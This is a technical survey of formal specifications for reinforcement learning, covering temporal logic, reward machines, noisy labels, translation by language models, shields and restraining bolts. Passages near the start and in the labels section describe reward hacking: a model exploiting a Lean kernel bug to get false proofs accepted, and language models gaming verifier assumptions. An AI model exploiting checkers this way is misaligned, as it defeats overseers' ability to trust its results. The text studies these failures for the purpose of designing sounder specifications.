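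When a model writes the specification itself, the verifier's acceptance alone is a poor measure of quality, because a specification that requires almost nothing of the program is easy to verify. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. They also measured how often the model's specification was stronger than the reference, and this share grew with reinforcement learning. The references also came from a language model, so a stronger specification is not necessarily the one a programmer would want.

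The checker itself can have faults. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in the kernel, the part of Lean that determines whether a proof is accepted. An independent checker also accepted the file, because the version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

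If a model in training found a bug of this kind, it could earn full reward for proving false statements. There is no sign that this has happened with Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked to.

Lean's developers have since made such exploits harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the compiler translates its code correctly. A version of con-leche in another programming language guards against compiler errors. Volunteers ran both versions and several other checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports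 that all of them accepted the proof, and that two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.

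## Whether a formal specification says what its author meant

A language model can earn full reward for proving a mistranslated theorem, and a robot can satisfy a temporal logic formula without doing what its designer wanted. Manganaris and colleagues expect formal specifications to be more expressive and concise than reward functions, and less open to exploitation. This expectation rests on three premises, each only partly true: that a correct formula is easier to write than a correct reward, that people and programs can find mistakes in the formula before training, and that the agent then optimises the formula.

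### Satisfying the formula in the wrong way

The safety rule of the warehouse errand is □¬atO, "never touch an obstacle". A robot that stands still forever satisfies it with probability 1, and moving cannot improve on that. The full errand formula avoids this because it also requires visits to X, A and E. A specification made up only of prohibitions can usually be satisfied by doing nothing.

Omitted side effects are harder to fix. The errand formula uses four propositions, and none describes the stock. If the robot knocks a crate of glasses off a shelf, no label changes, so the run has the same trace as one without the breakage. If the robot is slightly less likely to touch an obstacle on the route past the crate, it will take that route. A hand-written reward that omits the glasses has the same flaw, so using logic does not reduce the number of things a designer has to think of.

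Implications create a third problem. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use the example of a service robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

□(pickup → ○(¬pickup U deliver))

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a robot that never picks anything up satisfies this formula. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because the agent can often control whether the condition occurs. If each delivery succeeds independently with probability 0.95, a robot that picks up ten objects satisfies the formula with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The probability is 0.95 for a robot that picks up one object and 1 for a robot that picks up none, so the optimal policy is to pick up nothing. If the designer adds ◇pickup, the optimal policy is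 to pick up exactly one object.

A program can detect this problem by testing whether a run also satisfies □¬pickup. If it does, the part of the formula about deliveries had no effect. None of these three failures involves a bug in the learning algorithm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often optimising an objective exactly as specified, and this can also happen when the objective is a formula.

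### How well people write temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In a first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote and answered questions about short formulas. The researchers selected the questions that had revealed the most misunderstandings and gave them to three further groups. These are the shares of wrong answers:

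| Group | Translating English into LTL | Translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The researchers had picked questions that tend to cause mistakes, so people probably do better on an average formula. But the formulas were much shorter than a realistic robot specification.

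The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For example, "whenever the robot touches an obstacle, it stops at the next step" is □(atO → ○stop). Without the □ ("always"), the formula applies only to the first step. A robot that starts clear of obstacles then satisfies it whatever happens later, so training doesn't reward it for stopping after a later collision. Nine of the 11 students in the last group also misunderstood "until", taking "φ until ψ" to be true even if ψ never happens.

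Experts can also write a formula that a program would misread. In the full version of the office example from Manganaris and colleagues, the robot must also stay out of the conference room (C) when it is busy and visit the break room (B) at least once. They print the requirement as

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □C_busy ⇒ ¬C ∧ ◇B

with braces underneath that show a human reader where each part begins and ends. By the usual conventions, however, □ applies only to C_busy, and "and" binds more tightly than "implies". A program that follows these conventions would read everything before the arrow as one condition. A robot that never visits an office makes that condition false and so satisfies the whole formula.

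Some of the students' answers were wrong only because the English was ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues meant "Blue will turn on" to include the case where the blue light is already on, but several participants took it to mean that the light must be off first. This supports formal specification to some extent, because whoever writes the formula has to choose between the two readings.

It is still unclear whether formulas are easier to get right than rewards. In the study by Booth and colleagues, about half of the practitioners submitted a faulty reward for a small grid world, which is similar to the students' error rate in writing LTL. But the tasks were too different for comparing these error rates to answer the question. Answering it would require the same people to specify the same tasks in both ways.

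### How well people read it

A designer who cannot write a formula reliably might still be able to check one. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL* (2023) with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red players. Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

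This is the right question for reinforcement learning, because an agent may find any behaviour that satisfies the formula, including one that loses. The participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

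Replacing the symbols with English words or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The task was new to all the participants, who had to judge without the software that engineers would normally use. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method.

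Siu and colleagues also searched the literature for papers that describe temporal logic specifications as easy for people to interpret. They found 25 published from 2012 to 2022, none of which had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

Testing a formula by machine is more dependable than reading it. A program can quickly evaluate the formula on any run, without training an agent. The designer can try a run in which the robot stands still, one in which it skips X, and one in which it visits E first, and see which runs the formula accepts. The last run exposes the gap in the short errand formula from the first section. However, these tests only expose gaps that the designer thinks to test for.

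### When the labels are wrong

Even if the formula is right, the reward depends on the labels, which may be wrong. If the warehouse robot's vision system mistakes a blue poster near A for X, driving to the poster, back to A and on to E counts as a perfect errand and takes less time than the real one. An agent that tries many routes is likely to find the poster. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) finds that language models trained against a verifier similarly exploit its assumptions about what counts as correct.

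Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied a milder case. During training, the rewards came from a correct reward machine with correct labels. But the agent did not see these labels, so it had to estimate the machine's state with a fallible detector. The researchers compared three ways to do this:

- accept the detector's best guess at every step;
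- keep a probability for every machine state, and update it at each step as if the detector's errors were independent;
- train a neural network to estimate the machine state from the whole history.

The agents learned very different behaviour:

| World | Best guess | Independent updates | Network on the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Digs in the same places again and again | Digs in several places |
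| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the crossing, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen, then leave the house | Cleans the kitchen | Stays outside the kitchen | Cleans the kitchen |

The agent in the traffic world has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the best guess is always that the agent has broken no rule.

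In the kitchen world, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent has to enter the kitchen to find out. The second method treats every step outside as a new, independent chance that a chore is done. After t steps, it puts the probability that a given chore is done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98% after ten steps. The agent can therefore become almost certain that the kitchen is clean by staying outside long enough.

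The third method nearly matched an agent that saw the true labels, both in these worlds and in a fourth with a simulated robot car. Recurrent networks that did not use the reward machine learned very little. But in the three worlds that used deep learning, the third method's network had to be trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states, and a different reward machine would require a new network. On a real robot, the designer may have no correct labels even for training. The faulty detector would then also determine the reward, and the agent would learn to produce whatever detector outputs earn reward, whether or not they are correct.

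### Learning a reward machine from unreliable sensors

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem harder by not giving the agent a reward machine. Its method, Prob-IRM, turns the sensor readings into probabilities and samples possible traces from them. It then searches for a simple machine that explains most of the traces, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The agent tracks its belief about the machine's state and earns a reward when it becomes more confident that it has completed the task. For example, it earns 0.65 if that confidence rises from 10% to 75%. If the agent's beliefs often disagree with how episodes end, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

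Parac and colleagues tested the method on running errands in a grid office and touching moving coloured balls in order, with sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. On most tasks, agents using the method did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, but they took longer to learn. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

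At 80% accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, did somewhat worse with four and failed badly with five. If errors could occur only in recognising the required places, the probability of recording a success without error would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, for three places and 0.33 for five. Having fewer error-free examples makes it harder for the program to learn the right machine.

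A machine that defines the task exactly is not always the best way to track it through unreliable sensors. In one test, the learned machine did better than the correct one. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the correct machine's probability that the task was complete wrongly rose a little at each step, so episodes ended too early. This error built up more slowly in the learned machine.

Prob-IRM assumes that the environment correctly signals when an episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded. This is reasonable in a simulator. The poster example has no such signal, because the vision system's output is the only indication of success.

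### Translation by language models

Designers who don't want to write formulas can describe the task in English and have a language model translate it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (May 2026) presents one such translation system, and its results show that automatic checks are a poor test of meaning. Of the system's formulas, 93.7% were grammatical, and 86.2% also passed checks that at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed every check had the wrong meaning.

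That system did better than the general language models in the comparison, the best of which reached 15.4%, but those models dated from 2024. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026) tested newer models on a different set of requirements and found them accurate enough to be useful in practice, with only a few examples in the prompt. For one requirement, however, the models often reversed the implication, a mistake that is easy to overlook. For example, "Open the gripper only if it is at the slot" is □(open → atSlot). The reverse, □(atSlot → open), looks similar, but it allows the robot to drop the bread anywhere and forces it to open the gripper whenever it is at the slot.

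*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that longer and more deeply nested formulas are harder to translate, based on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas. The wording of the requirement also matters. In the August study, every model perfectly translated a requirement that the researchers had rated as hard for its many propositions, because its wording closely followed the structure of the formula.

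Ambiguous sentences make translations hard to score. One benchmark used in *LTLGuard* (2026), which combines small language models with logical checks, accepts only the reading that an expert had in mind. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) instead requires a translator to produce every intended reading of a sentence. It uses another language model as a judge because two correct translations may use different names for the same facts, which rules out a direct logical comparison. A designer with a new task has no reference formula and can use only the checks that most of the wrong formulas in the May study passed.

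### Inference from examples

Another option is to demonstrate the task and let a program find a formula that fits. The program can check that its formula accepts every demonstration, but many other formulas accept them too. A robot that visits X, A and E in that order satisfies "visit E", "visit X before E" and "make at least three stops". The formula "true" accepts every run, so the program also needs examples of failure or a rule that favours restrictive formulas.

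Roy and Huang's method, from November 2026, lets the program choose the examples. The user doesn't have to read any logic:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula from the list, constructs a run on which the two disagree, and asks the user to label it.
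4. The answer rules out the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula that disagrees with the user.
5. The program repeats this until it can't distinguish the hypothesis from any formula that remains.

In the delivery example, one hypothesis required a delivery at some point after each pickup but allowed a second pickup in between. The program showed the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejected it, and the correct formula became the new hypothesis. The user can also answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. With one such hint, the program needed 16 labelled runs instead of 20.

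Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, 16 of them in standard grid environments. When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target each time. This took about 16 labelled runs on average when any sequence of events was possible and about 12 in the grid environments, including an initial sample of ten. But the user was simulated and never made a mistake. The target formulas were also small, and the program was given their approximate size. Raising the size limit to nine symbols increased the time for one run to about a minute and the memory to 3.4 gigabytes. When the program used wrong hints to exclude formulas, it found the right formula only 54% to 74% of the time.

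A version that asked fewer questions compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time, and in the grid environments it ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs. Roy and Huang then checked whether random behaviour would reveal these errors. They detected 3 of the 135 with 60 random test runs per formula, and 21 with 300. The formulas they missed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. But a trained agent does not behave randomly. If the wrong formula accepts an easy shortcut that random behaviour almost never produces, training may lead the agent to take it every time.

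The program can find such errors by searching for runs on which candidate formulas disagree and asking the user about them. However, it searches only among formulas built from the propositions it was given. If these are "pickup" and "deliver", the program cannot discover that the user also cares about broken cups. The method also guarantees that the chosen formula is equivalent to the intended one only in the environment where the program asked its questions. In a simulated taxi, for instance, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent because delivery requires pickup. The difference may matter if the designer reuses the formula in an environment where delivery can happen without pickup.

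### Does formalising only move the problem?

A sceptic can argue that formal specification only replaces one source of error with others. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but has to choose propositions, build detectors for them and settle on one reading of the instruction. An agent will exploit a flaw in any of these as readily as it exploits a badly chosen weight. Side effects and faulty detectors support this argument, since the designer cannot find either by reading the formula.

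Designers can find errors in the logic itself earlier. A missing "always", a reversed implication or a wrong order of visits changes the verdict on some short run, and a person can judge that run before any training. The naive warehouse rewards allow a similar test, but a program has to compare the totals of two runs, because one total means little by itself. With a formula, a person can tell whether the verdict is right from a single run. User studies suggest that designers should rely on such tests rather than on reading the formula.

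A formula also makes it easier to find the cause of bad behaviour after training. If the robot satisfies the formula in 99% of runs and the designer still dislikes what it does, the problem is in the formula or the labels. If it satisfies the formula in only 60%, the learning algorithm or the shaped reward is the more likely cause, provided that a better policy exists. The designer has to judge the robot's behaviour from recordings, because the trace would show a visit to X even if the robot had only driven to the poster.

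## Choosing a formalism: expressiveness against tractability

A designer can state "never touch an obstacle" as a penalty, as part of a temporal logic formula, or as a rule that a separate program enforces. These options differ in expressiveness (the range of tasks they can state) and tractability (how feasible it is to compute with them and learn a good policy). Researchers have studied expressiveness in detail, but there is no comparable overall account of tractability, only separate results about automata, logics and learning.

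### Seventeen formalisms compared

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards, and abstract ones such as assigning an arbitrary number to each policy. It defines an objective as a ranking of all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The paper proves whether X can express Y for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

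This is a demanding test, because two formalisms that agree on the best policy may still disagree on the second and third. Like Skalse and Abate, Subramani and colleagues chose it because training often stops short of the best policy. The test is lenient in another way, because the designer knows all of an environment's transition probabilities and may choose a new objective for each environment. If a formalism fails even then, better knowledge of the environment will not help.

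### Why none of them replaces the others

Discounted reward machines, LTL and limit-average Markov rewards each fail on some ranking that the other two can produce.

Suppose a robot guards a room with a one-way door, and at each step it leaves with probability α. The designer wants α = 0 and considers all other values equally bad, because a robot with any fixed chance of leaving is certain to leave eventually. The formula □inRoom produces this ranking: its probability is 1 for α = 0 and 0 for every other α. A limit-average reward of 1 per step in the room gives the same two values. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, that reward has a return of

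1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − α))

which is 100 for α = 0, about 99.0 for α = 0.0001 and about 91.0 for α = 0.001. The return falls gradually as α grows. Subramani and colleagues proved that every discounted reward machine behaves this way here, because late rewards count for almost nothing. If all the policies with α above 0 tie, the policy with α = 0 has to tie with them.

It is debatable whether this ranking is desirable, since it rates a guard that stays for an average of a million steps the same as one that leaves immediately.

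LTL cannot express even some simple rankings. Suppose a robot can run a conveyor belt at three speeds, in an environment with one state and no randomness. Each fixed speed produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so no formula can rank fast above medium and medium above slow. Rewards of 1 for fast, 0 for medium and −1 for slow produce this ranking, whether they are discounted or averaged. In a random environment, LTL can make finer distinctions because the probability of satisfying a formula can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

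The limit-average reward of a run does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. If two corridors lead to the same charging station, where the robot then stays forever, both routes have the same average, whatever the rewards in the corridors. The formula ◇upperCorridor is true only for the upper route, and a discounted reward of 1 for entering the upper corridor also gives the two routes different values.

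Two more formalisms can each express a ranking that none of these three can. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for instance to encourage randomness. Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to the expected return. If that function is the absolute value, they can express the XOR task without memory.

### Expressive power that exists only on paper

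Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can all be expressed as a function that assigns a number to every infinite run, with policies ranked by their average. Some preferences cannot be expressed this way. A hospital might want deliveries to succeed in at least half of all runs and be indifferent to any higher success rate, but if successful runs get a higher number, a policy that succeeds more often always ranks higher.

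Subramani and colleagues also proved that a much simpler-looking formalism, a function applied to the discounted return of each run, has the same expressive power. Their proof encodes the entire run in one number. With ten possible transitions, rewards from 0 to 9 and a discount factor of 0.01, a run that starts with transitions 3, 7 and 1 has a return that begins 3.0701. The function can then recover the run from the digits and assign it any value. An ordinary floating-point number holds about 16 digits, so on a computer this works for roughly eight steps.

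Other highly expressive formalisms have similar problems. One combines several Markov rewards, but for its full expressiveness it needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, that is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable to optimise in general, but they did not measure tractability and leave the trade-off to future work. Their comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, although people mostly use reward machines for tasks that need memory. The proofs that a formalism cannot express something still hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive results do not. For example, in the original comparison, rankings based on how often a policy uses each transition can express every objective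 that reward machines can, but this is no longer true once policies have memory.

### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

Papers comparing the expressiveness of reward machines and LTL reach different but compatible conclusions because they concern different ways of turning a machine's outputs into a score. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL and equivalent to regular expressions. Subramani and colleagues find that neither formalism can express everything the other can. Le and colleagues translate every LTL objective into a reward machine.

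A machine that only accepts or rejects finite runs recognises exactly what regular expressions can describe. It is weaker than LTL in that it cannot judge tasks that never end. For tasks that end, it is more expressive than LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) note in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* that LTLf covers only the star-free regular expressions, a smaller class. For example, a two-state machine can check that a robot has visited its charger an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can.

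A reward machine with discounted rewards cannot express the guard robot's objective, and LTL cannot express the conveyor belt's. With limit-average rewards, a reward machine can capture every omega-regular objective, as long as it reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels.

"Capture" has a weaker meaning here than in the comparison of 17 formalisms, though. Le and colleagues require only that the reward-optimal policies also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. In the simpler version of their translation, the machine rewards only one way of satisfying the formula forever, so two policies that both satisfy it with certainty can score 1 and 0. This does no harm if training finds the best policy, but the scores are a poor measure of policies that fall short of it.

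### How large the automaton gets

An automaton's size limits what a designer can do with a formula. The standard construction first turns an LTL formula of length n into a nondeterministic automaton with up to about 2ⁿ states. Making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. According to *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012), no method can avoid the double exponential for LTL as a whole. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) gives a family of formulas whose length grows linearly with a parameter k, but whose deterministic automata need at least 2^(2ᵏ) states. The bound is 256 states for k = 3, 65,536 for k = 4 and about 4.3 billion for k = 5.

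This blow-up rarely occurs with formulas that people write for actual tasks. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence of this for LTLf. A program can also shrink any finite automaton to the smallest equivalent one.

When subtasks can be done in any order, the smallest automaton for the task grows quickly with the number of subtasks. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024), a robot has to visit five cells in any order and avoid nine others. The automaton has 33 states, which matches one state for each of the 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of visited cells and one for failure. Combining it with environments of 100, 400 and 2,500 states gives products of 3,300, 13,200 and 82,500 states. On the largest product, one of the exploration strategies failed to learn a satisfactory policy. Visiting the five cells in a fixed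 order would need only 7 automaton states, while visiting ten cells in any order would need 1,025.

An automaton's size matters most for methods that process the whole automaton before acting. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) points out that DeepLTL, which takes a formula as input, is restricted to relatively simple tasks because it enumerates sequences through the entire automaton. A learner that tracks only the current automaton state can build states as it reaches them.

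The designer can also get a smaller automaton by describing the past instead of the future. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) studies two logics for infinite runs. Both build their formulas from statements about finite prefixes, such as "infinitely many prefixes satisfy ψ". The upper bound on the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length if ψ is an LTLf formula, but singly exponential if ψ refers only to the past. The designer benefits from this on tasks that have a short description in the past tense, such as "the robot is at E and has been to X".

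### Planning is cheap where learning is not

Discounted and limit-average rewards are about equally hard to optimise once the designer has the product MDP and knows its transition probabilities. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes that optimal strategies for both take polynomial time to compute. However, the time is polynomial in the size of the product, which may be enormous.

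When the transition probabilities are unknown, discounted reward machines have a PAC guarantee, whereas limit-average rewards and all LTL formulas except the finitary ones have none. In the guard robot example, the objective's value jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as α exceeds 0, so it depends on arbitrarily rare events. Discounting removes this jump, which both limits what discounted rewards can express and makes the learning guarantee possible.

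### Formulas about numbers and data

In LTLf, "the robot has picked up the right box" is a single yes-or-no symbol, and somebody has to write the code that decides when it is true. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues propose in *Do It for HER* to put the condition itself into the formula. In their warehouse example it reads

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

LTLf modulo theories allows any first-order formula in place of a symbol. For example, a formula can state that the robot is within distance r of the object, the object has the right ID, and it weighs less than 10. A theory defines what the signs in the formula mean, for instance as arithmetic on real numbers or lookups in a database.

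The full language is undecidable, which means no program can determine for every formula whether some run satisfies it. If the underlying theory is decidable, a known procedure eventually confirms every formula that some run satisfies, but it may never halt on a formula that no run satisfies.

Much of the difficulty comes from the lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. A formula can use it to require that a counter rise or fall by exactly 1 between steps, and can also test whether the counter is zero. A few such counters can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether there is a run that satisfies the formula would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

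Olivieri and colleagues therefore drop lookahead and keep the ordinary "next" of temporal logic, so that every first-order condition concerns a single moment. A program replaces each condition with a letter and compiles the resulting plain LTLf formula into an automaton in the usual way. At each step of training, a general-purpose solver acts as the labelling function by determining which letters are true, so the designer writes only the formula.

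The restriction matters little for most rewards. A designer can no longer write "the car moved less than 0.1 since the last step", but can write a condition on the speed if the state includes it. The theory can still cause undecidability. Arithmetic on real numbers is decidable, even with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", because a procedure can eliminate them.

### Hindsight replay and the parking tests

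Rewards from such formulas are as sparse as other logic-based rewards. Olivieri and colleagues address this by combining CRM, which reuses each move for every state of the automaton, with hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for learning from failed attempts.

If a car aims for the point (0.18, 0.14) but stops at (0.10, 0.05), its run earns no reward. Hindsight replay stores a second copy of the run in which the goal is the point where the car stopped, so the copy counts as a success. The neural networks take the goal as an input, so what they learn about reaching one point carries over to nearby points and, over time, to the real goal.

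CRM and hindsight replay address different problems. If the car never ends up correctly parked, none of CRM's copies contains a reward for parking, but hindsight replay creates one. The combined method copies each run once for every automaton state and then relabels the goals. An automaton with six states yields 12 artificial runs for each real one.

The tests used a simulated car park and DDPG, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering and throttle. There were four tasks:

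- pass one checkpoint, then reach a point;
- pass two checkpoints in any order, then reach a point;
- pass one checkpoint, then park in a bay at the correct angle;
- pass two checkpoints in any order, then park in the bay at the correct angle.

Olivieri and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each task. DDPG on the product alone failed completely on both parking tasks. CRM matched the best methods on the first two tasks but fell behind on the third, where the main difficulty was finding the goal. On the fourth task, only the combination of CRM and hindsight replay learned a successful policy. To get any meaningful learning on that task, the researchers needed longer episodes (300 steps instead of 200) and larger training batches (1,024 examples instead of 256). With a simulated two-jointed arm, the differences were smaller and no method was consistently best.

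These experiments compare ways of replaying experience using the same language, so they do not show that first-order formulas outperform hand-written labels. The parking formulas contain no quantifiers, and a few lines of ordinary code could evaluate them. The practical gain is that a new task requires only a new formula. The more expressive language also made hindsight replay easier to apply here, because the goal's coordinates are written in the formula, where the program can identify them as numbers to vary, rather than hidden inside a hand-written labelling function.

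### Rules to enforce instead of reward

A reward can penalize violations but cannot prevent them, especially early in training. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to generate a shield automatically from an LTL formula. If the agent chooses an action that would violate the formula, the shield substitutes another.

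Checking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose a robot can change its speed by only 1 cell per step at each step. If it is moving at speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it has touched nothing yet, but braking still takes it 2 cells and then 1 more, so a collision is certain. For a simple safety rule, a program can find all such states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the rule is broken.
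2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states appear.

The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. From every unmarked state, at least one action remains.

This computation requires a model of the environment. The original method, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), uses an abstraction that can omit anything irrelevant to safety. The paper argues that some model is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. The shield requires no information about the learning algorithm, so it works with deep networks as well as tabular methods. In all the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better.

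In a random environment, every action may carry some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, model such cases as an MDP, so somebody has to supply probabilities as well. Shielding is harder when the agent sees only part of the state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields for this setting from a partial model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that finding a policy certain to reach a goal while avoiding danger is EXPTIME-complete under partial observability, so the worst case takes exponential time. Methods based on logical solvers still scale well in experiments.

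*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the resulting safety as provable, but the proof applies to the model of the environment. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the robot may still hit the wall. A shield also does little to enforce requirements that something happen "eventually" or "again and again" without a deadline, because no single action violates them while success remains possible.

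De Giacomo and colleagues use restraining bolts to impose rules on an agent that someone else built. These rules can depend on information the agent doesn't observe. In their example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where the items and people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt adds the rule that the robot must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Checking this rule requires each guest's identity, age and past orders, none of which the robot observes.

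The bolt has access to this information and tracks the rule with an automaton. It gives the robot the automaton's current state and an extra reward when the run satisfies the rule. It needs no model of the party or the robot, only the rough size of the robot's own rewards. The robot cannot see anyone's age, but it may learn to treat guests at different tables differently if the seating is always the same.

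The restraining bolt does not force the agent to comply, and De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent conforms "as much as possible". Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per delivery and the bolt adds 10 for an evening without violations. If five minors ask for beer, the robot gets more reward by refusing them all, but if 20 ask, it gets more by serving them. Choosing the size of the bolt's reward is the old problem of setting a penalty weight, which they treat as outside the scope of their paper.

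### Matching the formalism to the task

Different parts of one task can need different formalisms. In the warehouse, the map is usually known, so a shield can keep the robot away from fixed obstacles. The formula then has to cover only the visits to X, A and E, and the designer no longer has to weigh collisions against deliveries. If the errand has a real deadline, LTLf is enough, and full LTL would give up the PAC guarantee without any benefit. It usually makes sense to use the least expressive formalism that can express the task, because a more expressive one usually requires more states or samples, or loses a guarantee.

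| Formalism | What it adds | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | The baseline: standard algorithms and a PAC guarantee | No memory; weights set by hand | The state already records everything that matters |
| Several rewards with constraints | Limits such as a permitted rate of violations | Specialised algorithms | Goals conflict and the designer can name an acceptable limit |
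| Discounted reward machine | Memory of stages, rewards for partial progress | A larger state space; a preference for early rewards | Staged tasks in which speed matters |
| LTLf with a fixed horizon | An exact pass or fail, compiled automatically | Sparse rewards; a step counter; in the worst case a doubly exponential automaton | Tasks with a real deadline |
| LTL and omega-regular objectives | Duties that never end | No PAC guarantee for most formulas; settings that depend on the environment, or convergence at an unknown time | Patrols and other standing tasks |
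| STL with robustness scores | Measured quantities, time intervals, credit for near misses | Scales set by hand; a higher average score can mean more violations | Robots with reliable measurements |
| LTLf with first-order conditions | Numbers and data inside the formula | Undecidable with lookahead; solver calls during training | Many tasks over the same variables |
| Proof checker or program verifier | A verdict that covers every input | Sparse rewards; people must check the statement | Mathematical proofs and verified software |
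| Shield | Prevention of violations, even during training | A model of everything relevant to safety | Safety rules in a well-understood environment |
| Restraining bolt | Rules about facts the agent cannot observe | A reward weight; no enforcement | Rules that one party imposes on another party's agent |
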